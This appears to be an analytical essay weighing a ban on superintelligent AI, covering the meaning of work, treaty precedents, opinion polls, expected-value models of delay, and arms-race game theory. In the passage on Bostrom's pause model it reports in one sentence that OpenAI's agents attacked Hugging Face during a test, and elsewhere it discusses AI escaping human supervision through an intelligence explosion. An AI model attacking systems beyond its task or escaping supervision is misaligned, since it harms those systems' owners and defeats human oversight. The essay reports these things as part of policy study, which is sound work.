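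Bill McKibben, an American writer best known for his work on climate change, worries about what people would have left to do. His book *Enough* (2003) opposed human genetic engineering, advanced robotics and nanotechnology. Genetic engineers were trying to make people cleverer while robotics engineers were making sure that machines would surpass them anyway, so McKibben asked: "What, in other words, are we being enhanced for?" (quoted in Gunning's 2003 review of the book).

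In *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, McKibben (2003) describes training for months to finish a marathon in three hours and 20 minutes, a time he calls arbitrary. By about mile 23, the race had become more a test of his mind than of his body. A machine could have covered the distance faster, but that would have been beside the point. Another of his essays, *More Than Enough*, praises a grower who spends all year working out when to plant, water and pick, and who is deeply happy without being rich. McKibben thinks people in the West are already so short of meaning that they sometimes have to manufacture it by running marathons.

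By 2019 McKibben was applying the argument directly to AI. In Sierra's *Bill McKibben Talks About “Falter”*, an interview about a later book, he mentions mass unemployment but is more troubled by the "almost philosophical danger" that being human would no longer be special or interesting.

In *Enough already*, a review of the book, the science journalist Ronald Bailey calls McKibben's case against technological innovation foolish. McKibben's argument is stronger when it concerns being useful than when it concerns being the best. Sport and games suggest that people can enjoy an activity at which machines surpass them. People still run marathons even though cars are faster, and they still play chess decades after a computer beat the world champion. But a doctor's work has meaning largely because patients need it, and she can't restore that meaning by treating people as a hobby after machines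 have become better at it.

Another objection, a liberal one, is that people disagree about what makes life meaningful, so a government shouldn't forbid a technology to protect one view of it. McKibben, as quoted by Bailey, replies that the technologies he opposes are the most "anti-choice" anyone has thought of, because they take away the freedom of every later generation. His reply has some force for AI, because someone who would rather work without it can do so only while employers will still pay for the result.

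Weng's and McKibben's arguments apply even to machines that don't surpass everyone at everything. Conflicts of interest and the loss of useful work could both begin with AGI, and McKibben's complaint already applies to some current systems. Anyone persuaded by these arguments should find a law that bans only superintelligence inadequate.

### The model of a treaty against altering the species

These losses would be widely shared, but that alone doesn't give anyone a right to stop AI developers. The legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi tried to establish such a right for another technology in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), which proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Its members would have to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos or reproductive cells that carry deliberate inheritable changes.

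Annas and colleagues argued that people hold human rights as members of a single species, so a technique that changes the species could undermine those rights. They also warned that creating a new human species or subspecies could easily end in genocide or slavery. Everyone therefore has a stake in the decision, and no scientist or corporation has "the moral warrant to redesign humans". Annas and colleagues wanted a body representing everyone on the planet to decide democratically whether to allow such techniques. Until that body decided, they wanted the techniques banned in every country, since scientists and laboratories can move.

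Superintelligence would not alter the human genome, so the argument doesn't apply literally. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that anyone who expects war between ordinary humans and engineered "posthumans" could extend the fear to AGI, and Aguirre calls superhuman AI a "replacement species". But the draft convention was also meant to protect the engineered children, who might be deprived of their rights, and a machine may have no rights to protect.

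The claim about moral warrant applies to AI much better. Annas and colleagues say that no one has the warrant to design a new virus that could kill large numbers of people either, an example that doesn't involve changing the species. A company that builds something capable of permanently ending human self-government is likewise deciding for billions of people who never asked it to. The principle needs a limit, because the printing press and the internet also changed life for everyone without a worldwide vote. It is most plausible for changes that are both fundamental and irreversible. Supporters and opponents of superintelligence disagree about whether it would be such a change.

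The convention had advantages as a model for legislation that a ban on AI would lack. It forbade a definite act. A doctor knows when she is implanting a cloned embryo, but no comparable moment marks when a model becomes superintelligent. Cloning people also had few defenders. According to Annas and colleagues, by 2002 virtually every scientist with an opinion thought it unsafe to attempt a pregnancy with a cloned embryo.

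Their standard of proof would also be too weak for AI. They quote a form of the precautionary principle and add in brackets that the proponent must show that an activity is "more likely to be beneficial than harmful". Taken literally, this would let a developer build a superintelligence with a 49% chance of doing more harm than good.

The United Nations never adopted a cloning treaty. France and Germany proposed one, but on 6 November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to suspend discussion of it until late 2005, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In February 2005 the committee narrowly backed a non-binding declaration instead. A diplomat said its text was intentionally ambiguous, McCook reports in *UN bans reproductive cloning*. Few governments wanted cloned babies, but they disagreed about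 cloning embryos for research. Talks on superintelligence could fail in the same way if governments disagree about the ordinary AI research that a ban would also restrict.

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, is a narrower rule that restricts interventions in the human genome. *Heritable human genome editing* describes a traditional view that human rights law protects the genome's integrity. The rule is a precedent for legal protection of a common human inheritance, but it didn't prevent the birth of the first gene-edited children, in China in 2018.

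The idea that humanity as a whole has a stake in AI has since entered American politics. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The next month, in The Atlantic, he asked whether humans should remain in control of the planet or give way to another dominant species.

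### Cures, future minds and the right to decide

Humanity also has an interest in the longer lives and escape from poverty that a ban would withhold. That interest is as universal as any interest in self-government, and the people who need these benefits most may care little for McKibben's worries about meaning. People who can afford a doctor can more easily praise the life of a contented grower. Aguirre replies that AI tools could deliver the benefits without AGI. He may be right about most of them, but the tools might take years longer.

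It is also unclear who could decide for humanity. Annas and colleagues thought the United Nations was obviously the only candidate. Its General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, and many member governments were not freely elected. But AI companies have even less authority to decide for everyone. If no one can legitimately choose, that is another reason to prefer a ban that later generations can lift, although it would also impose a decision on people who live their whole lives under it.

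Some people think human interests are not the only ones that count. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) attacks the campaign statement of October 2025. Its writer considers it humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty" to give birth to superintelligent "mind children". He hopes people will remain relevant but opposes any ban. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis went further and suggested that it might not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity, since they would be more intelligent and one planet's inhabitants are insignificant on a cosmic scale.

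This equates intelligence with value. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that highly intelligent successors might not be conscious, and might have no use for humour, love or friendship. Future minds could still matter a great deal if they were conscious and lived well. That possibility is a serious objection to a permanent ban like the one Sanders wants, but a weak one to the 2025 statement, which would still let people create such minds once its conditions were met. By then, people might also know better whether the minds would be conscious.

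Mindplex's writer also argues that a ban would be dangerous in itself. If the West stopped, China would continue, North Korea or Iran might build a superintelligence in secret, and criminals might make their own from leaked code. He writes that the only viable defence against a bad superintelligence is a good one, much as antivirus software defends against viruses.

The point about China is serious, and it restates the military necessity objection. But it is an argument against a ban that only the West obeys, which the 2025 statement doesn't call for. Criminals are a less plausible threat while frontier training needs a building full of specialised chips, although they could use a model that someone else had built and failed to protect. The larger flaw is in the proposed defence, because a good superintelligence could police the others only if its makers knew how to make it good. The statement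 calls for scientific agreement on that before anyone proceeds.

### What polls can tell us about consent

Both the 2025 statement and Annas and colleagues make public agreement a condition for going ahead. No country has held a referendum on superintelligence, so opinion polls are the nearest substitute. Aguirre claims that overwhelming majorities want slower, more careful development and don't want smarter-than-human AI that would replace them. The polls support his claim about slower, more careful development better than his claim about smarter-than-human AI.

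In autumn 2026, the AP-NORC Center, run jointly by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Companies can therefore hardly claim that the public wants them to speed up.

However, this result doesn't measure support for a ban, because the question was only about speed. Someone who finds the pace too fast may want stricter testing, protection for jobs, or fewer chatbots in schools rather than a ban. And a person content with today's pace might still support a ban on superintelligence because it seems remote and undesirable.

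The Future of Life Institute asked more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. In it, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the fast, lightly regulated development they saw at the time. The 64% combines people who would never accept superintelligence with people who would welcome a safe one. Both groups can support the 2025 statement, but only the first clearly supports a permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, and few respondents are likely to say they want something built before it is safe.

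In a British poll, support for regulating AI depended heavily on the measure proposed. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Support for the ban was still a clear majority, but 27 percentage points lower. On the precautionary argument, however, a strict enough requirement to prove safety could amount to a ban.

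Support might fall further if the question mentioned a drawback of a ban, such as slower progress against cancer or a rival country continuing to develop advanced AI, and might rise if it mentioned extinction. Neither wording would be neutral, because each describes an outcome that one side of the debate expects. Most people have had little reason to think about superintelligence, so their answers probably depend heavily on the description they have just heard.

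How much support a ban needs also depends on whether the government or the developers must show that the public backs them. If a government needs majority support before it forbids something, the American and British results are encouraging for campaigners but not decisive. Those results are a much bigger problem for developers if they need public support before they build, as the 2025 statement calls for, because very few respondents want them to carry on as they are.

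Americans and Britons together make up only about 5% of humanity. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of almost 24,000 adults in 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and people who like AI products may still not want a superintelligence. But campaigners who claim to speak for humanity can't assume that the Chinese public shares the American public's unease.

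## Calculations that weigh catastrophe against the cost of delay

A ban on superintelligence could save people the technology would have killed, but it could also let people die of diseases the technology would have cured. Economists and philosophers have built models to work out which effect is larger. The models need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and most such estimates come from asking experts.

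### How likely experts think catastrophe is

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI research venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Opinions varied widely. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

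The median had been 5% in the previous survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023 with 2,778 responses and a response rate of 15%. The question in these surveys covers futures in which people survive without power as well as those in which everyone is killed, so Scher's summary that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance of everyone being killed is too narrow.

Other sources are harder to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 70%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers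 by the news site Cybernews. In that poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

Some insiders give higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. Both spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

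All of this is a weak basis for a calculation. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer, and they may be less worried than those who did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says the methods are substantially stronger than is typical, and mentions a larger survey with a response rate of only 4%. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what the missing researchers think. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies now publish less. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. One would expect similar dates for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people and for being able to automate every occupation, but the researchers' answers put an even chance of the first at 2042 and of the second at 2098.

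A government considering a ban needs to know the risk with the ban and the risk without it. Even a perfect survey of this kind would provide neither figure, because a respondent who answers 10% has already allowed for whatever precautions they expect. The choice of average also matters, because a calculation of expected deaths that used the mean would start with almost twice the risk of one that used the median.

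### Jones: economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a chance of killing everyone. Society decides how long to use it. One more year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

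Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6% and the gain is 10%, so people should start using AI. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should never start. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

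Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so with δ at 1% they should stop using AI once v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as wealth grows. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

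Jones's second model is closer to a decision about a ban. Society either never uses AI or uses it once and takes the whole risk immediately. Using it is right if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI that doesn't kill everyone)

Welfare is the satisfaction of everyone alive now and in the future, with future satisfaction discounted. Jones assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, that 1% of people die each year, and that the discount rate, after allowing for births, is 1%. With γ at 2, welfare is about 325 units without AI and 342 with it. Welfare without AI is therefore 95% of welfare with it, so the highest acceptable risk is about 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare with AI rises to 458 and the highest acceptable risk to 29%.

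| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would not justify a 10% risk of extinction, but doubling life expectancy to 200 years would. Extra money can add only so much satisfaction, whereas extra years of life are in the same units as the years lost to extinction. Unless γ is close to 1, growth alone is not worth the danger, so an economic defense of the race to superintelligence depends on the promised medical advances being achieved.

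Caring more about the future makes the result more extreme in both directions. Jones lowers the discount rate to slightly below zero and assumes infinite consumption and a γ of 2. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if it halves them. The second figure rises because all later generations would also live longer, and the model adds up their extra years with almost no discount.

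The 91% figure applies only if the choice is between using AI now and never using it. If people could build it safely 50 years later, the generations after that would have the longer lives anyway, and accepting a 91% risk to avoid the wait would make no sense. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. A correction of August 2025 reports an error in the code used to produce the table of optimal pauses. With the error fixed, pausing is optimal in some cases.

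Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, and that this could justify more caution. Humanity can recover from losing 10% of its population but not from extinction.

### Bostrom: the best time to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how delay would affect only people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He therefore compares developing it to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

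In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

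Few supporters of a ban want to wait forever, so Bostrom's model of timing is more useful. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

p0 is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m0 and m1, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the bracketed expression is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. If the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. With Bostrom's values of 0.025 for m0 and about 0.0007 for m1, the bracketed expression is 1.07 and the best delay is about eight months.

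| Fall in risk each year | Launch risk today of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying advanced AI is worthwhile only while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe fast enough to outweigh the deaths that occur during the wait. The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Very slow research achieves too little to justify waiting, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. Nobody has measured how fast research reduces the risk, and it is not obvious how anyone could without a reliable measure of the risk itself.

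Discounting matters just as much. If the launch risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, distant centuries of extra life lose value and the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan makes it 4.4 years. All four versions assume the same risk and research progress, so the differences come entirely from how people value their own futures.

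Bostrom's death rate also biases the results towards an early launch. He gets 2.5% a year by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. Among 8.2 billion people, that would be about 205 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The current rate is lower because most people now alive will die decades from now, rather than at a steady rate from today. If the risk starts at the survey's median of 10% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives no delay with a death rate of 2.5%, but about four years with 0.8%.

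### A pause before launch or a ban on building

Bostrom then separates the time it takes to develop AGI from a pause between developing it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the actual system. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. His slogan for developing AGI quickly and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If the initial risk is 20%, AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, the best plan is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years.

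This is an argument against most proposed bans, which would stop developers from building the system. The argument assumes that a finished but undeployed superintelligence is safe to study. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If the danger begins in the laboratory, some of the work behind the rapid progress Bostrom expects would cause the accident that progress is meant to prevent.

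He also models tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. Developers then decide when to launch using a rule based on the results, instead of fixing a date. In one scenario, the rule lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years, because good results allow an earlier launch. A ban with conditions for lifting it could work the same way if its tests could detect danger and governments acted on the results.

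Better medicine would weaken Bostrom's case for speed. If death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before superintelligence arrived, and people discounted the future by only 1.5% a year, many of the pauses he calculates to be best would lengthen from months to years, and some to decades. So if the AI tools that Aguirre proposes delivered even part of the medical progress he expects, a ban would do less harm by delaying superintelligence.

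Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* attacks Bostrom's paper for leaving out the enormous number of people who might live in the future, a number Bostrom was long known for stressing. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström regards this as a way of escaping responsibility for an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and he thinks developers should first obtain the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

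The objection about preferences is serious, because Bostrom's figures describe what would maximise a person's expected years of healthy life, and many people also care about whether humanity continues. He does consider people's concern for their families, but he expects those wishes roughly to cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake. No similar wish for an earlier launch offsets the wish for humanity to outlive everyone now alive.

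### How long a ban could be worth its cost

A simpler calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a chance p0 of killing all L people alive, and that building it after a ban of T years has a smaller chance p1. Suppose also that AI would have prevented b deaths in each year of the ban. Building now causes p0 × L expected deaths. Waiting causes p1 × L, plus the b × T deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only present lives, the ban pays if

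T < (p0 − p1) × L / b

Every input in the example below is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a ban, p0 | 10% | The survey median, though it also covers loss of power |
| Risk after the ban, p1 | 5% | None; it supposes that research halves the risk |
| Lives at stake, L | 8.2 billion | Roughly the world's population |
| Deaths AI would prevent each year, b | 30 million | About half of all deaths |

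The ban removes five percentage points of risk, which is worth 410 million expected lives. Dividing that by the 30 million lives lost per year of delay gives a break-even point of about 14 years, which is not the ideal length. If research halved the risk in five years, a five-year ban would save a net 260 million lives, while a 14-year ban would save almost none on balance.

The two assumptions with the least support affect the result most. If research reduced the risk only from 10% to 9%, the longest justified ban would be less than three years. If AI prevented 10 million deaths a year instead of 30 million, it would be 41 years. The lower figure could easily prove correct, since new treatments take years to test and reach poor countries slowly. With the 205 million deaths a year implied by Bostrom's death rate, the longest justified ban would be two years, which largely explains why his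 model favours speed at risk levels where this one allows a long ban.

To halve the risk within 14 years, researchers would have to reduce it by about 5% a year. If the ban also stopped their work, the risk would be the same after the ban as before it (p1 = p0), and no length of ban would justify the delay.

If future generations count, the deaths during a ban are a tiny loss compared with everyone who might ever live, so the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom showed in 2003 that this view could justify very long delays. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against these other dangers. In the model, waiting is right for as long as safety research lowers the risk from AI faster than the other risks accumulate. Suppose the other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that safe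 AI would remove them. A ban that lowered AI risk from 10% to 5% would then improve humanity's chance of survival if it lasted less than about 54 years. At 0.5% a year, the limit would be about 11 years. Concern for the future therefore supports a long ban only if the world is otherwise fairly safe. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

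### What happens if someone breaks the ban

All these calculations assume that everyone obeys. Suppose instead that the risk is 5% after a ban that everyone keeps, but 20% if somebody breaks it in secret. If q is the probability of a breach, the overall risk is

(1 − q) × 5% + q × 20% = 5% + 15% × q

This is more than the original 10% whenever q is above one third. A ban with more than a one-in-three chance of failing therefore leaves the world in greater danger than no ban, even before counting the cures it delays. The next table includes those delayed cures, assuming that the ban delays them by its full length whether or not someone breaks it.

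| Chance of a secret breach | Overall risk | Longest ban that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 13.7 years |
| 10% | 6.5% | 9.6 years |
| 20% | 8% | 5.5 years |
| One third | 10% | None |
| 50% | 12.5% | None |

The 20% is also an assumption, but there are reasons to think a secret project would be more dangerous than an open one. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Work may continue in secret or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security may shift work to the armed forces, with less outside scrutiny. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the ban, so that whoever breaks it makes a sudden leap in capability. But a hidden project would have fewer chips and researchers, and might never succeed.

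The result is sensitive to the assumed risk from a secret project. If that risk were 40%, a one-in-seven chance of a breach would be enough to cancel the ban's benefit. If it were 10%, the same as for open development, a breach could cancel the benefit but could not raise the risk above its starting level.

Enforcement therefore matters at least as much as the estimates of doom that dominate the public argument, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Under maximin, the ban wasn't worth having as long as any secret project remained possible, whereas here a ban with a 10% chance of failing is still worth having for nine years. Inspectors could help by making a breach less likely and by discovering one before it produced anything dangerous.

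Bostrom warns that a strict global enforcement regime could become a permanent ban or even a totalitarian system. He sees more promise in a limited agreement for when American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems. Both sides would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. Either government's willingness to agree depends on what it fears the other might do in secret.

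## Why military rivalry could block a ban, and how inspection changes that

Governments can usually survive a rival's new weapon because they have time to copy it or find a defence, but advanced AI might not leave them that time. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) considers the idea that AI systems as capable as skilled humans would design their own successors, so fast that people could barely supervise the process. A state that built such systems slightly before its rivals might soon be too far ahead for them to catch up.

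### The military necessity objection

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) worked out what such an *intelligence explosion* would mean for an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Britain followed three years later. In AI, a lead of even a few months could leave a rival many technological generations behind. The leader might then be able to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent safely, so states that distrusted each other would have a strong reason to hurry.

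Shulman and Armstrong also thought an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Because AI research requires only skilled people and computers, inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member country. Other states can punish a nuclear violation after they discover it, but a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

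Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey reports two more arguments. Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term AGI in work on nanotechnology and international security, argued that automation could make countries more self-reliant and so less inclined to cooperate. James Miller, the economist who expected most nations to cheat on a treaty, thought that just suspecting a rival of making progress could lead a country to start a nuclear war. A country losing the AI race might strike first, even if it expected retaliation to kill most of its population.

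Security scholars today draw a similar conclusion from history. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, and usually give more weight to its value. States have widely renounced chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, dismisses the assumption that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals".

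Together, these arguments make a strong case. Superintelligence would have no substitute, a state without it might be defenceless, and a violator might become too strong to punish. The claim that a project would be easy to hide has weakened the most, because a frontier model now needs so many chips.

The claim about decisive military advantage is also disputed. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike. The attacker could never rehearse the operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, vary its movements at random and disconnect equipment from networks. If he is right, a nuclear power could lose the AI race without risking invasion. But Karl Mueller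 of the research organisation RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, which may be quite different from what it can do.

### Refusing, cheating and leaving

People who say that rivalry makes a ban impossible may mean that states will refuse to sign it, sign it and cheat, or sign it and leave in a crisis. Each prediction needs a different answer.

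The historical finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues is the best evidence that states will refuse. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, adds that states have a weak record of controlling information technologies. They have no binding treaty on cyberattacks, for example, and no agreement at all on military automation. This record counts less against a ban on training superintelligence than against limits on how armies use AI, because training, unlike a cyberattack, has a large physical footprint. Lamberth and Scharre also note that states can sometimes ban a weapon more easily before their armed forces rely on it, as they did with blinding lasers.

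Some countries refuse a deal because they fear the other side will cheat, and good inspection can remove that fear. Others refuse because they disagree over the terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best possible version of it. A country ahead in AI would want a ban that froze its lead, while a country behind would want time to catch up first. Inspection can't settle that disagreement, but politics sometimes can. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of a 2026 book, the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

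Inspection helps most against cheating, but only if someone acts on what the inspectors find. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. A government that expects this response has little reason to fear getting caught.

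Inspection can't stop a state from leaving openly. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. In a severe crisis, each government might leave simply because it expected its rival to. But a state that expels inspectors alerts its rivals. How long they have to respond then depends on its *breakout time*, the time it needs from deciding to break the ban to obtaining the banned capability. If a treaty left idle data centres intact, a large training run might take only a few months. If it required members to dismantle them, rivals would have longer to respond. Equal breakout times would also help, because whoever left first would gain only a short head start.

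### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. In the more hopeful *assurance game*, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and defects only if it expects the other to defect. Whether a race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how dangerous the two governments think superintelligence is.

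Suppose two equally matched states can either keep a ban or build superintelligence. A state gains 10 if it builds alone and loses 10 if only its rival builds. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and each loses 2 from the effort. Both states lose 100 if there is a disaster, which is equally likely whether one state builds or both do. The figures are invented. The table gives the average result for one state.

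| Chance of disaster | Both keep the ban | It builds alone | Both build | Rival builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | −2 | −10 |
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −6.9 | −14.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −21.6 | −28 |

With a 5% chance of disaster, the state does better by building, whether its rival keeps the ban (4.5 rather than 0) or builds (−6.9 rather than −14.5). The rival reasons the same way, so both build, and each ends up with −6.9 instead of the 0 it would get if both kept the ban. With a 20% chance, a state whose rival keeps the ban does much better by keeping it too. Keeping it becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster passes one in eleven, or about 9%, where ten times the chance of survival equals a hundred times the chance of disaster.

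Above that point, trust still matters, because a state whose rival is building does better by building as well. It faces the danger either way and might as well try to win. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the state should keep the ban only if it thinks there is less than about a 12% chance that its rival is secretly building. If the chance of disaster is 20%, that threshold rises to 65%. In an assurance game, inspectors therefore help by reassuring governments that would rather comply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make verification a key part of their draft treaty because the parties would not trust each other.

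The case for restraint is stronger if racing itself adds to the danger. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety. Suppose a single project has a 10% chance of disaster and a race between two has a 30% chance. Joining the race then yields −31.4 and staying out yields −19, so restraint is better whatever the rival does. But a leader who considered defeat half as bad as extinction would still join.

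This is why Shulman thought leaders might cooperate on AI more than they usually do. He and Armstrong argued that states have stronger reasons to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons, because merely developing AI endangers everyone. But both governments have to believe in the danger, and each has to know that the other does. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and the other thinks it is 2%, the less worried government has a reason to build in secret. The more worried one can foresee this, so it has a reason to build too.

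### How much inspection is enough

A state that is tempted to cheat compares what it could gain with what it could lose. Let G be its gain from cheating that nobody detects, P its loss if inspectors catch it, and d the chance that they do. If complying is worth zero, cheating is worth

(1 − d) × G − d × P

on average. This is zero or less, so that cheating does not pay, when

d ≥ G / (G + P)

Under the inspection condition, if a country gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 30 if caught, inspectors need only a 25% chance of catching it to deter the violation. If the loss is 5, they need a 67% chance.

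| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss of 30 if caught | Loss of 5 if caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 67% |
| 100 | 77% | 95% |

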